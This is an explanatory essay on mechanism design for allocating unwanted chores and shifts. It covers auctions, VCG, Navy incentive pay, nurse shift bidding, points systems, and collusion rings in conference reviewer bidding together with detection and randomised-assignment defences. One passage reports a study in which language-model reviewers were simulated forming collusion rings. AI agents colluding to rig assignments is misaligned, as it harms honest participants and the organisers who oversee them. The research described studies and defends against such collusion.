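In a *second-price auction*, each person bids the lowest payment they would accept for a chore. The lower bidder does the chore and receives the *other* person's bid. With Ana and Ben's costs read as euros, honest bids give this result:

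| | Ana's bid | Ben's bid | Who does it | Payment | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call shift | 50 | 40 | Ben | 50 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 30 | 35 | Ana | 35 | 5 |
| Meeting minutes | 20 | 25 | Ana | 25 | 5 |

The employer pays Ana and Ben €110 for work that costs them €90. The extra €20 is what the employer pays to get them to be honest, and each of them keeps €10 of it as profit.

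Ana's bid determines whether she does a chore, but not how much she is paid for it. The cleaning pays her €35 whatever she bids, so she wants it if it costs her less than that, and an honest bid gets her the job exactly when it does. If she bid €36 for the cleaning, she would lose a job that would leave her €5 better off. If she bid €39 for the shift, she would be paid €40 for work that costs her €50.

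Her earlier lie (41, 36 and 23) now leaves her with only the minutes and reduces her gain from €10 to €5. It still hurts Ben, who does the shift for €41 and the cleaning for €36 and gains only €2.

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule* extends this to any number of people and to costs that aren't additive. The software chooses the assignment with the lowest total reported cost, then pays each person the amount by which their presence reduces everyone else's costs.

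Suppose there are two night shifts in a row. Either shift alone would cost Ana €30 and Ben €40, but both shifts would cost Ana €80 and Ben €100. The cheapest assignment is one shift each. Without Ana, Ben would have to do both, which would cost him €60 more, so she receives €60. Ben receives the €50 he saves Ana.

Ana's gain is her payment minus her own cost. This always equals the cost the others would bear without her, minus the total cost everyone bears with her. She can't influence the first amount, so she gains most when the total is lowest, and the software minimizes the total if she tells the truth. With the original three chores, Ben would bear €100 alone and the best total is €90, so Ana gains €10. Her lie raises the total to €95, which reduces her gain by €5.

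These methods measure dislike in euros, so a person's bid also depends on how much they need the money. If Ben is short of money, he may bid €40 for a shift he dreads, while a richer colleague who barely minds it asks for €60. The auction then minimises the cost in money by giving the shift to Ben, even though he dislikes it more.

### When the team has to fund itself

A household, or a team whose employer won't contribute, would have to pay the €110 itself. If Ana and Ben put in €55 each and bid honestly, both end up €45 worse off, which splits the €90 equally. But then Ana has a reason to lie. If she bids €41 for the shift instead of €50, Ben still does it, but the bill falls by €9 and her half by €4.50.

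Making each person's contribution depend only on the other person's bid removes the reason to lie, but the contributions then no longer add up to the right amount, even when there is only one chore.

To keep people honest and always pick the cheaper person, the rule has to pay whoever does the chore exactly the colleague's bid on top of anything they would get or pay otherwise. If the extra were higher, someone whose cost was slightly above the colleague's would underbid to get the job, and if it were lower, someone slightly cheaper would overbid to avoid it. The two contributions must therefore add up to the higher of the two bids. Suppose Ana's cost could be 20 or 40, and Ben's could be 10 or 30:

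| Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Contributions must add up to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 |

The first two rows involve four contributions: Ana's when Ben bids 10 and when he bids 30, and Ben's when Ana bids 20 and when she bids 40. They have to total 60. The last two rows involve the same four contributions, but here they have to total 70. The same contributions can't have both totals, so a rule that is efficient and strategyproof can't also balance its budget. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved much more general versions of this in the 1970s.

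A team can get close by giving up a little efficiency. Suppose a shift would cost five colleagues €10, €20, €30, €40 and €50. The software randomly picks one of them to sit out the auction and pay the winner, and the other four hold a second-price auction. Nobody's bid affects whether they have to pay or how much, so bidding honestly is still the best strategy, and the money balances exactly. The shift goes to the wrong person only when the software picks the colleague with the lowest cost to sit out. The shift costs €12 on average, compared with €10 if the right person always took it and an average of €30 if it were assigned at random. The payer may resent handing over €20 or €30 for a shift that somebody else works.

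*Two-year Results of an Emergency Department Night Shift Buy-out Program* describes an academic hospital's emergency department that tried to fund something similar internally. Its 56 faculty physicians could buy out of night shifts after a year of service, while the department hired more doctors who work mainly at night. The department wanted the scheme to be cost-neutral, which required "careful balancing of incentives".

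The scheme drew objections about fairness. Croteau, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Letter to the Editor*, agree that in an ideal group everyone would share nights evenly, but note that many departments already let senior doctors opt out, which leaves more nights to the most junior. The department that used the scheme had previously allocated nights by academic rank. A price at least lets junior doctors opt out too, if they can afford it.

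### The busiest person

A manager may care less about the total time worked than about when the last person finishes, and VCG can do badly by that measure. Suppose five people have five tasks to do, and each task takes Ana 59 minutes and anyone else 60. VCG gives Ana all five because she is the fastest at each, so she works for 295 minutes. With one task each, the team could have finished in 60 minutes.

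In 1999 Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen conjectured that no strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance could improve on VCG's worst case, in which the busiest of *n* people works *n* times as long as necessary. Early proofs showed only that, under any such rule, the busiest person may have to work at least some small constant, such as 2 or 3, times as long as necessary, however large the team. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved the full conjecture in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023).

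The limit holds even if the employer has unlimited money and computing power. The theorem implies that every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance does very badly on at least one possible team, though not necessarily on every team. Rotation, for example, is strategyproof and would handle Ana's five tasks almost perfectly, but it would do very badly in a team where each person is quick at one task and takes a week over the others.

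Randomizing the rule roughly halves the limit. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proves that no rule that is truthful in expectation can guarantee a ratio below (*n* + 1)/2. An existing rule achieves (*n* + 5)/2, so for a team of nine the best possible guarantee is between 5 and 7.

Their proof rests on how much one task's assignment can depend on which other tasks are present. They show that any truthful rule with a finite guarantee can be replaced by an essentially equally good one in which no assignment depends on the joint effect of *n* or more tasks. Such a rule can't coordinate a great many small tasks well.

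To see why, take a team of one generalist and eight specialists. An hour's worth of tiny tasks can go only to the generalist. For each specialist, there is another hour's worth that only that specialist or the generalist can do. In the best schedule, the specialists do all the shared tasks and everyone works for an hour. But when few tasks are present, the restricted rule has to treat each one almost as if it were the only one, and a lone task doesn't show which of two people is the generalist. The rule can't change its behaviour fast enough as more tasks appear, so on average the generalist gets half of the eight hours of shared tasks plus the hour nobody else can do, which makes five hours.

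Truthful rules can do much better when people differ only in overall speed and everyone knows how big each task is. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Archer and Tardos that a truthful rule can then achieve the best possible finishing time. A support desk with standard tickets may be close to this case, but not if one technician is good at networks and another at printers.

### Sailors name their price

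The US Navy has long had trouble filling posts in some places. It used to order sailors to go or let shore work there count as time at sea. In June 2003 it began auctioning posts at three bases: Naples and Sigonella in Italy, and Misawa in Japan. *Evaluation of the Assignment Incentive Pay (AIP) System* (Golfin, Lien and Gregory, 2004) examined the first months of the auctions for CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy.

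Sailors enter the extra monthly pay they would need to take a post, up to a maximum set by the Navy. After about two weeks, the official who assigns posts picks the lowest bidder among those who qualify. Nobody else sees the bids. The winner receives the amount they bid, so this is not a second-price auction.

The Navy had to force few people into the posts. Of more than 950 sailors selected by March 2004, 42 had not volunteered. Average winning bids varied widely:

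| Post | Average extra pay per month |
|---|---|
| Sigonella | $291 |
| Naples, most posts | $320 |
| Naples, communications station | $811 |

The communications station often demanded much longer hours than other shore posts. Bonuses in Naples averaged $980 for information technology specialists and $52 for sailors in one other occupation. A single bonus for everyone would have overpaid one group or attracted nobody from the other. These averages leave out posts that no volunteer took, so they understate the cost of filling every post.

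Golfin and colleagues estimated that converting a post from sea-duty credit to the auction saved about $2,200 a month. By that estimate, the savings were at least seven times the cost for most posts in Italy and 2.8 times the cost for the communications station. But the Navy would get these savings only if it outsourced other shore jobs that it had kept open to give sailors time ashore.

### Did the sailors inflate their bids?

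When the employer pays people what they bid, an honest bid gains them nothing. Ben would ask for more than €40 for the shift, and if he knew Ana's limit was €50, he would ask for €49. The employer would then pay about as much as in a second-price auction. But if Ben asks for too much, the shift goes to Ana, who minds it more.

Nimon and Hall (2007), in *Empirical analysis of the efficiency of job assignment auctions*, measured this kind of inflation in an experiment where winners were chosen on both their bids and their qualifications. When the bid's weight rose from 10% to 50%, bids fell by about 28%. Unless people bid less than they needed at the 50% weight, more than a quarter of the average bid at the 10% weight was padding.

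They also say the Navy didn't use a truthful auction because having to consider moving and training costs as well as bids rules one out. That seems too strong when the costs are known sums. Suppose one sailor bids $300 a month and would cost $100 a month to move, while another bids $250 and would cost $200. The first is cheaper overall, at $400 against $450, and the Navy could pay that sailor $350, the bid at which the two would have tied. Sailors would then do best by bidding honestly. A truthful auction becomes much harder to run if an official weighs qualifications case by case after seeing the bids, or if bids count for so little that a sailor could bid an enormous sum and still win.

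In Naples and Sigonella, average winning bids for most posts were below the typical maximum of about $400, so sailors didn't all ask for as much as they could. But bids could still have been inflated, because the bids don't distinguish a sailor who needed $290 from one who bid $290 but would have gone for $100. Golfin and colleagues argue that competition keeps bids low even when the maximum is high, but they didn't test whether a higher maximum led the same people to bid more. They also didn't look for bidding rings, groups of sailors who agree to keep their bids high.

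Sailors may also be tempted to wait for the maximum to rise. The Navy raised its maximums in September, November and December 2003 because too few people were applying, and the highest one went from $450 to $1,200 a month in six months. Raising the maximum seems to help fill posts. Golfin and colleagues estimate that 8.2% of posts were filled in each two-week round with a maximum of $700, compared with 3.8% with a maximum of $400. But when only two or three sailors are qualified for a post, raising the maximum also gives them a reason to hold out, together or even separately, because each extra $100 a month is worth $3,600 over a three-year posting.

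Golfin and colleagues proposed reviewing the maximum whenever a type of post had attracted no applications for three rounds, or six weeks. This would help the Navy react quickly, but any sailor who knew about the rule could work out that the maximum might go up if nobody applied for that long.

Hansen and Koopman (2005), in *Military Compensation Reform in the Department of the Navy*, cite another CNA study that raised concerns about such gaming and suggested encouraging competition and early bids. The U.S. Navy also made waiting risky. Under a 2006 policy that the Board for Correction of Naval Records quoted in a 2025 case, sailors get no extra pay if they let their negotiation window lapse and the Navy then assigns them to one of these posts. The Navy still describes the maximum payment as a way to control bids.

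### Nurses bid for shifts

Hospitals began similar auctions at about the same time, for shifts that would otherwise go to agency nurses. At St. Peter's Hospital in New York State, nurses went online to bid an hourly rate for open shifts, within a range the hospital posted. The lowest bidder won if skills and other factors were equal. CBS News' *Nurses Pick Pay And Shifts Online* reports that the hospital filled more than 127,000 hours this way from 2001 and saved more than $1.7 million. The average bid was $37 an hour, about 30% above base pay, while agency nurses cost $49.

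Relias Media's *New York hospital markets successful job-bidding site* gives somewhat different figures. In 2002, bidding filled 43,400 hours at an average of $37 an hour, compared with about $54 for agency nurses, and the hospital saved $980,000. The difference in hourly rates accounts for only about $738,000 of that, so the hospital must have counted something else too.

Nurse vacancies fell from 11% to 5% at St. Peter's, and from 20% to 7% at a South Carolina hospital that copied its bidding system. Neither figure has a comparison group. Hospitals were also hiring foreign nurses and offering bigger signing bonuses in those years, so bidding probably wasn't the only cause of the drop.

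One nurse told CBS News that she always asked for $30 an hour for the early shift and had never been rejected. In an auction that pays people their own bids, someone who never loses could probably ask for more and still win. She valued the early shift because it left her afternoons free to take her son to therapy, and she may have preferred certainty to a few extra dollars. Other nurses may ask for more, particularly in a unit where only three people have the right training.

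A hospital in Louisiana used open bidding instead, which The Ind's *Bid Time* compares to eBay. The first nurse claims a shift at 1.5 times base pay, the next offers 1.4 times, and so on down to 1.1. If Ana and Ben bid this way, Ben would only have to undercut Ana until she gave up, so he would be paid roughly the lowest amount she would accept. That is close to what the second-price rule pays, and neither has to guess the other's bid. But everyone can see who undercut whom, which makes an agreement to keep prices high much easier to enforce.

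A hospital described by American Nurse had software that offered both auctions and points, but chose to post fixed rates. Managers offered ordinary pay or, with a director's approval, time-and-a-half or double pay for shifts that were hard to fill. A nurse offered a single fixed rate has nothing to exaggerate and can only accept or decline. But if pay doubles when nobody volunteers, the nurses have the same reason to wait as the sailors.

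All these nurses were volunteering for extra work. The hospital could still call an agency if bidding failed, which limited how much the nurses could ask for. A team that has to cover its own night shifts has no such limit on what its members can ask.

### Rationing complaints

Many employers can't pay extra, and few couples would want to pay each other for housework. They can still discourage exaggeration by limiting how often people may complain.

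Suppose Ana and Ben must cover one night shift between them each week. For each person, independently, the week is equally likely to be bad for working the shift (a burden of 50 points) or mild (20 points). The software asks both which it is, gives the shift to whoever says "mild", and tosses a coin if they give the same answer. If Ben is honest, Ana's average burden is 13.75 points a week when she is honest too, but only 8.75 if she always says "bad". So both will always say "bad", and the software will assign every shift by coin toss.

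Now suppose Ana and Ben may each say "bad" only five times in ten weeks. Saying it lowers Ana's chance of getting that week's shift by 50 percentage points, whatever Ben says. Her chance falls from 100% to 50% if he says "bad", and from 50% to 0% if he says "mild". So she does best to save her five complaints for the weeks she minds most. If she moved one from a bad week to a mild one, she would on average be 10 points better off in the mild week and 25 points worse off in the bad one.

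The ration isn't perfect, because Ana may have seven bad weeks in ten, or only three. But luck evens out over longer periods. If each of them knows all their bad weeks in advance, the average total burden works out like this:

| Rule | Total burden per week |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 35.0 |
| One complaint each in 2 weeks | 31.3 |
| Five complaints each in 10 weeks | 29.3 |
| Fifty complaints each in 100 weeks | 28.1 |
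| No ration, but both are honest | 27.5 |

The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that this idea works very generally. If a group faces many similar, independent decisions, the designer can require each person to report each kind of preference about as often as it is known to occur. With enough linked decisions, people do best by being almost entirely honest, and the result can be as close to efficient as the designer wants.

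In a team of more than two, people can gain in the short run by guessing what others will say. Suppose the software gives a shift to someone chosen at random from those who say "mild", or from the whole team if nobody does. In a team of five, if all four colleagues say "mild", complaining lowers Ana's chance of getting the shift from 20% to zero. If all four complain, complaining lowers her chance from 100% to 20%. If she expects everyone else to complain about New Year's Eve, she might save her complaints for that shift even if she doesn't mind working it much.

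A ration also can't distinguish someone who exaggerates from someone who really has more bad weeks. If nights are always terrible for Ana and never bother Ben, equal rations will still split the shifts evenly. Linking decisions shows *which* weeks someone minds most, but not who minds nights more overall. A parent of a newborn would need a larger ration, and the employer would have to check that claim separately.

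### Points that run out

Ana can't know in week two whether week nine will be worse. Points give her more flexibility than a fixed number of complaints, because she can spend a lot in one week and a little in another. Researchers call such points *artificial currency*. People spend these points themselves, whereas in the pseudomarket the software made the purchases for them.

*Online Resource Sharing* (2025) studies a simple points system for allocating something people want. Everyone starts with a fixed budget of points, the highest bidder wins each round, and only the winner spends points. Two people who share a night shift could use it to bid for weeks off. Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 points for ten weeks. If Ana spends 20 points a week to skip the first five weeks, she has none left, and Ben can skip the other five for one point each, finishing with 95 points he can't use.

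Both have therefore misjudged their spending. Ana spent too much on mild weeks, and Ben may have done a shift or two early on that he would gladly have spent 30 points to avoid. The last week is a problem even for careful planners. Leftover points are useless afterwards, so both will bid everything they have, and their bids will depend on how much they have saved, not on how much they mind the shift.

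*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) shows how to convert a payment rule into one that uses points. The software runs the payment rule in every round and deducts the payments from fixed budgets of points. Once someone's budget is too small to cover the largest possible payment, the software treats all their later reports as zero. That person stops winning if the team is allocating goods, but for chores a report of zero means "I don't mind at all", so someone who ran out in March could get every night shift until the summer. A designer can avoid this by putting such people back on ordinary rotation.

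Another remedy is to let points circulate. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) contrasts budgets that nobody can replenish with systems that keep the total constant, either through direct payments between users or by redistributing what they pay. For chores, the person who gets out of a shift can pay the person who does it. Suppose Ana has 60 points and Ben has 140. Ben bids 61 to skip the Christmas shift, and Ana can't match him. She works it and receives his 61 points, which leaves her with 121 and him with 79, so she can outbid him to skip New Year's Eve.

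Circulation doesn't prevent hoarding. If everyone saves for December and bids almost nothing in October, the October shifts are assigned almost at random. To limit hoarding, the employer can cap balances or make points expire. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) uses the strictest version, in which people spread their credits over several items and can't save, exchange or transfer them. For example, a ward could give each nurse 100 points to spread over one month's shifts. This would stop nurses from hoarding points from month to month, but also from saving them for a month when they have a wedding to attend.

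Even with good budgets, points make honesty only approximately the best choice. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) describes an earlier result in which the incentive to be honest holds up to an error of order √(log *T* / *T*) over *T* rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore cuts the error by a little less than half, so points work better for a hospital ward that fills several shifts every night than for a couple who divide the chores on Sundays.

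It also works better for teams whose members stay. A nurse who is about to resign has no use for points after the last shift and can spend them all on avoiding work in the final few weeks. The employer could prevent this by buying back unused points, but that takes money, and people would then bid as if the points were cash.

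## Limiting what groups gain by coordinated bidding

The guarantees so far mostly cover one person lying alone. Even a strategyproof rule may let Ana and Ben gain by changing their reports together.

The nomination rule for chores is truthful in expectation, but two people can still gain by coordinating their nominations. Nominating a chore lowers a person's own chance of getting it and, in a team of five, raises each colleague's chance by 5 percentage points. Suppose everyone nominates one chore, and Ana and Ben both mind the night shift most. If they are honest, both nominate it, and each raises the other's chance of getting it. Instead, they agree to each nominate their second-worst chore, which the other hardly minds. The other three people nominate other chores.

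| | Night shift | Data cleaning | Phones | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's cost | 50 | 49 | 10 | |
| Ben's cost | 50 | 10 | 49 | |
| Ana's chance if both are honest | 5% | 20% | 20% | 14.3 |
| Ana's chance with the pact | 20% | 0% | 25% | 12.5 |

Ben gains the same 1.8 points. Each colleague's chance of the night shift falls from 30% to 20%, but the chances of cleaning and of phones each rise from 20% to 25%. A colleague who barely minds nights (10) and hates the other two chores (50 each) ends up 4 points worse off.

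A rule is *group strategyproof* if no group can misreport in a way that helps at least one member and hurts none. A weaker version rules out only lies that help every member. Rotations and simple lotteries pass both tests because they ignore stated preferences. Choosing in order, with fixed quotas, passes the weaker test because whichever member of the group chooses first already gets the best of what is left. It can fail the stronger test when someone is indifferent. If Ana chooses first and minds two chores equally, she can take the one that a friend choosing later would rather avoid.

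Even the stronger test covers only one round. If the order changes every month, Ana can leave Ben a mild chore in January, and he can do the same for her in February.

Strategyproofness does make pacts fragile. Honesty is Ana's best choice whatever Ben does, so she would gain another 0.2 points by secretly breaking the pact and nominating the night shift. But if the team repeats the draw every week and Ben responds by no longer cooperating, she gains those 0.2 points once and loses 1.8 points in every later week. Two friends who share a rota could therefore easily keep such a pact going.

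### How much a group can gain

*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* measures the gains from collusion for three rules under which a person who lies alone can at most double what they get. All its results are for goods, which it treats as divisible for the first two rules in the table and indivisible for taking turns. The table shows the most value members of a group of up to *c* people can get by colluding, as a multiple of what they would get by being honest.

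| Rule | If every member gains by at least this factor | If one member gains as much as possible and no member loses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Nash welfare | 2 | *c* + 1 |
| Probabilistic serial | *c* + 1 | *c* + 1 |
| Taking turns | *c* + 1 | No limit for two or more people |

A group can manipulate maximum Nash welfare by hiding its interest in items that nobody else wants. Suppose ten people share ten divisible items. Two friends value every item at 1, while the other eight people have no use for the first two items and value the rest at 1. If everyone is honest, everyone can get one item they want. If the friends instead claim to have no use for the first two items, the rule splits the other eight evenly, 0.8 each, and has two items left that nobody claims to want. If it happens to give those to the friends, each friend gets 1.8, while everyone else drops from 1 to 0.8.

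The friends can't get round the limit of 2 by taking turns at being the big winner, because the proof limits the group's total gain. In a group of four, one member could get five times what they would get by bidding honestly while the other three gained nothing, but over four such rounds each would average only twice their honest value. Under probabilistic serial, which lacks this limit, all four could get nearly five times their honest value in the same round.

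A designer can't use these figures for chores, where taking turns already lets a lone liar gain without limit.

### Conferences where the papers are the chores

The best evidence on coordinated bidding comes from computer science conferences, where software assigns thousands of submitted papers to reviewers. Many reviewers have also submitted papers to the same conference. Reviewing is unpaid, many find it burdensome, and some organisers now require authors to do it. Reviewers *bid* by marking how willing they are to review each paper. The software combines the bids with a score for how closely each paper matches the reviewer's past work.

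In the documented fraud at these conferences, colluders try to get particular papers, usually each other's, so that they can recommend them for acceptance, rather than to avoid work. Their method carries over to night shifts. They agree outside the system on what to enter, the software can't detect whether a stated interest is real, and people outside the agreement are worse off. The reward is probably smaller for night shifts, since an accepted paper can help someone get a job.

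Littman, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes how authors in these *collusion rings* tell each other the titles of their anonymous submissions, hide their connections and bid on each other's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They then write glowing reviews and may lobby the senior organisers. Some have sent threatening emails to honest reviewers. Littman relies on an investigation by the organisers of one unnamed conference, so outsiders can't check the details. Such conferences accept only 15–25% of papers, and many have to limit how many they accept, so a ring's success can take a place from an honest author.

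Bids strongly influence which papers reviewers are assigned. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) quotes figures from the 2021 conference of AAAI, an association for AI research. Reviewers had bid positively on 77.4% of the papers they were assigned, and the organisers estimated that about four in five of those matches might not have happened without the bid.

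More recently, strangers have begun to advertise for partners on social media. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, argue that such pacts should collapse. Once a reviewer is assigned a partner's paper, inflating the review takes effort, risks punishment, and doesn't help the reviewer's own paper, which the partner is reviewing. Both partners can foresee this, so neither should bother to start.

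Yet the advertisements come back with every round of submissions. Xing and Brian attribute this to how easily partners can check on each other. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, there is another deadline every few months, and the online groups remember who returned a favour. Staff who share a rota can enforce a pact even more easily, because they see each other's shifts every week.

### What cheating looks like in the bids

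Real bids don't come labelled as honest or collusive, so Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues ran a mock conference in a graduate course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students bid on 28 invented paper titles, first honestly and then as if they were cheating. Most belonged to rings of two to four people, while a few worked alone, each with one target paper. The instructions warned them that the organisers were looking for suspicious bids. The data contain 35 honest sets of bids and 31 dishonest ones.

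Fourteen of the 31 cheats bid positively on exactly three papers, the number each reviewer would get. Honest reviewers were much more likely to bid on more than three. Eleven cheats mostly bid for their ring's papers and stayed neutral on most others in their field, while nine marked most of those other papers as unwanted. Four bid in a circle, each for the next member's paper.

The students cheated because the instructions told them to, so the data can't show how common cheating is. But the data do show that a check for one suspicious pattern would miss many cheats.

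In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether more sophisticated software could find the rings. They planted rings of different sizes in two sets of bids that they assumed were honest, one mostly real and one synthetic. The members of each ring bid on some or all of each other's papers. The programs looked for groups with unusually many bids on one another's papers, a method that has caught fraud elsewhere.

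Detection worked badly. Colluders whom every program missed could still get assigned up to 30% of the papers by other members of their group in one dataset and 24% in the other. Up to 54% of colluders in the first dataset and 35% in the second had at least one of their own papers assigned to a fellow member without being detected.

When ten people in a ring all bid on each other's papers, which should make them easiest to detect, no detection program named a group that overlapped the true ring by more than 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. A program that named ten people and got five right would score 5/15, or 33%, slightly better than the best program did.

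In that example, five honest people would be wrongly accused of fraud, which Jecmen and colleagues call a serious danger. Honest specialists in a small field also bid on each other's papers, which can make them look like a ring. On a ward, three parents who all ask for the school holidays off would look much the same as three friends who had agreed to coordinate their requests.

The programs used only data on who bid on what and who wrote what, so extra data might help. But in the newest results, from simulations by Xing and Brian, no detector scored above 0.322 out of 1 against a ring that disguised its bids in several ways. The score accounts for both missed colluders and false alarms.

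Overall statistics don't reveal a ring either. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small conference with language models as reviewers, then reran it with rings among them. The rings got more than twice as many of the papers they wanted and scored them about two points higher, out of ten, than honest reviewers did, but the effects on the whole conference were modest. In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, collusion pushed out 70 honest papers, while the average quality of accepted papers changed by 0.002.

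### Capping the chance of any match

Since organisers can't reliably find the rings, they can make the assignments harder to control. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, propose a cap on the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. The software gives each pair of a reviewer *r* and a paper *p* a match score *S*(*r*, *p*) and chooses a probability *F*(*r*, *p*). It maximises

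the sum of *S*(*r*, *p*) × *F*(*r*, *p*) over all pairs,

subject to three conditions:

- Every probability is between 0 and the cap, *Q*.
- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviews it needs.
- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take.

The software then draws an assignment with those probabilities. It finds a loop of reviewer-paper pairs whose probabilities are between 0 and 1, and shifts probability around the loop until at least one of them reaches 0 or 1. It picks the direction of the shift by a weighted random draw, so that each pair's overall chance of being assigned stays the same. It repeats this until every probability is 0 or 1.

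For example, three reviewers might split three papers, one each. One reviewer, Kai, has a deal with paper A's author. The paper is a poor match for him, with a true match score of 1, but an enthusiastic bid raises the score to 9.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 1 (9 if he lies) | 5 | 4 |
| Lena | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Omar | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Without a cap, honest bids give Lena paper A, Kai paper B and Omar paper C, for a total of 21. If Kai lies, he gets A for certain. With a cap of 50%, the software has to toss a coin between two complete assignments. It chooses the pair of assignments with the best average score, and Kai's lie changes which pair that is:

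| | Kai's chance of paper A | Average total of true match scores |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, everyone honest | 0% | 21 |
| No cap, Kai lies | 100% | 16 |
| 50% cap, everyone honest | 0% | 17.5 |
| 50% cap, Kai lies | 50% | 17 |

So the cap lowers match quality by 3.5 points when everyone is honest and raises it by only one point when Kai lies. Match quality alone wouldn't justify the cap here unless lies were very common. The better argument for it is that it halves Kai's chance of writing a dishonest review.

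A big conference loses less because most papers have several suitable reviewers. In a test on reconstructed data from a 2018 conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues also simulated a dishonest bidder on the same data. The reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never got it without bidding, but could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. The cap limited that chance to 50%, however extreme the bids.

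If two partners' draws are independent, a 50% cap lets both get the paper they want at most a quarter of the time. The cap also makes the pact harder to enforce because, as Xing and Brian point out, a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and lost the draw. This only works if bids stay private, which is a reason not to publish what each team member asked for.

A small team needs a much tighter cap than a conference does. Suppose one of five people has to work each night shift, and Ana and Ben coordinate to avoid it. With a cap of 50%, the other three could end up with every shift. With a cap of 25%, those three can take at most 75% of the shifts, so Ana and Ben have to take at least 25%. Their equal share would be 40%. Only a cap of 20% would guarantee that they take that much, but it would also make the rule a lottery that ignores preferences.

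Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues do not address what colluders write once they are assigned each other's papers to review. Similarly, a cap on shift assignments would not stop friends from swapping shifts afterwards.

### Breaking up reciprocal pairs

Another defence targets the simplest kind of pact, in which two people bid for each other's papers and both get them. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits probabilities and also penalises such pairs. In the first phase of AAAI 2026, it matched 22,495 papers with reviewers and produced no reciprocal pairs, while the previous year's method would have produced 950. It kept 97.2% of the best possible match score.

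Most of that protection against pairs seems to come from the penalty. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on an invented conference with 20,000 papers and a cap of 90%. The cap alone kept 99.9% of the match score but left 86 reciprocal pairs, the same number as with no cap. A cap that lets a colluder succeed nine times in ten barely lowers the match score because it prevents very little. The full method, which includes the penalty, left one pair and kept 97.4% of the score.

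A ring of three can avoid the penalty by bidding in a circle, as four of the students did. Banning longer circles is possible, but it lowers match quality further, and a ring can always get around the ban by adding another member.

Organisers could also rely less on bids and more on automatic text matching, but people can manipulate that too. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah found in *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* that colluders can make a poor match look like a good one. This worked less often when the software had to consider more of each reviewer's past papers and when it averaged over them instead of using the closest match. An employer whose software infers skills from documents should expect similar problems, and the same two precautions might help.

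### What the conferences changed

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, first assigned papers partly at random in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues write that the organisers chose settings that added only moderate randomness and kept the result close to the best possible match. In 2025 the conference also relied less on bids. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) attributes this to collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts.

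AAAI tightened its rules again for its 2027 conference after receiving evidence that people were coordinating their bids. AAAI (2026) announced that its main assignment runs would not let two people review each other's papers if both had bid to do so. Reciprocal pairings can also arise without such bids, especially in narrow fields, so the software heavily penalises those pairings instead of banning them, and the organisers check the resulting reviews for suspicious scores. Anyone who arranges reciprocal reviews to inflate scores risks penalties ranging from rejection of their papers to a ban of several years.

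This seems a sensible way to treat coincidences. If two nurses keep ending up with each other's preferred shifts, a ward could likewise check how that happened before accusing anyone.

Reviewers can also lie to stay away from a paper. They have to declare conflicts of interest, and the software never assigns them papers where they have declared one, so a false declaration works much like Ana's fake meeting. NeurIPS warns in its 2026 handbook that authors who try to influence assignments this way may have their papers rejected without review.

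Other new rules deal with people who don't do the work, which is closer to the problem of unwanted shifts. At NeurIPS in 2025, the organisers could withhold the reviews of an author's paper until that author had delivered the reviews they owed. They could also reject papers co-authored by a grossly negligent reviewer. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues explain in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* that late and poor reviews threatened the conference's long-term survival.

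ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language technology conferences, went further. Since its January 2026 round, all authors have had to register as reviewers unless they already hold a more senior role. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) says papers by authors who don't will be rejected automatically. According to its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, it had already decided in 2025 to bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting to the next round, and to give the best reviewers public recognition and a chance of free online attendance.

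ICML, another large machine learning conference, acted against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 people who were reviewing as a condition of submitting. The organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions, so not all of these cases are evidence of shirking.

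These penalties are powerful because every author wants something from the conference. But rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who did their share. This may make them press a lazy colleague to do the work, but it is hard on a student whose supervisor forgot a deadline. A hospital has nothing comparable to withhold from a nurse, and it would need exceptions, as Deliveroo did.

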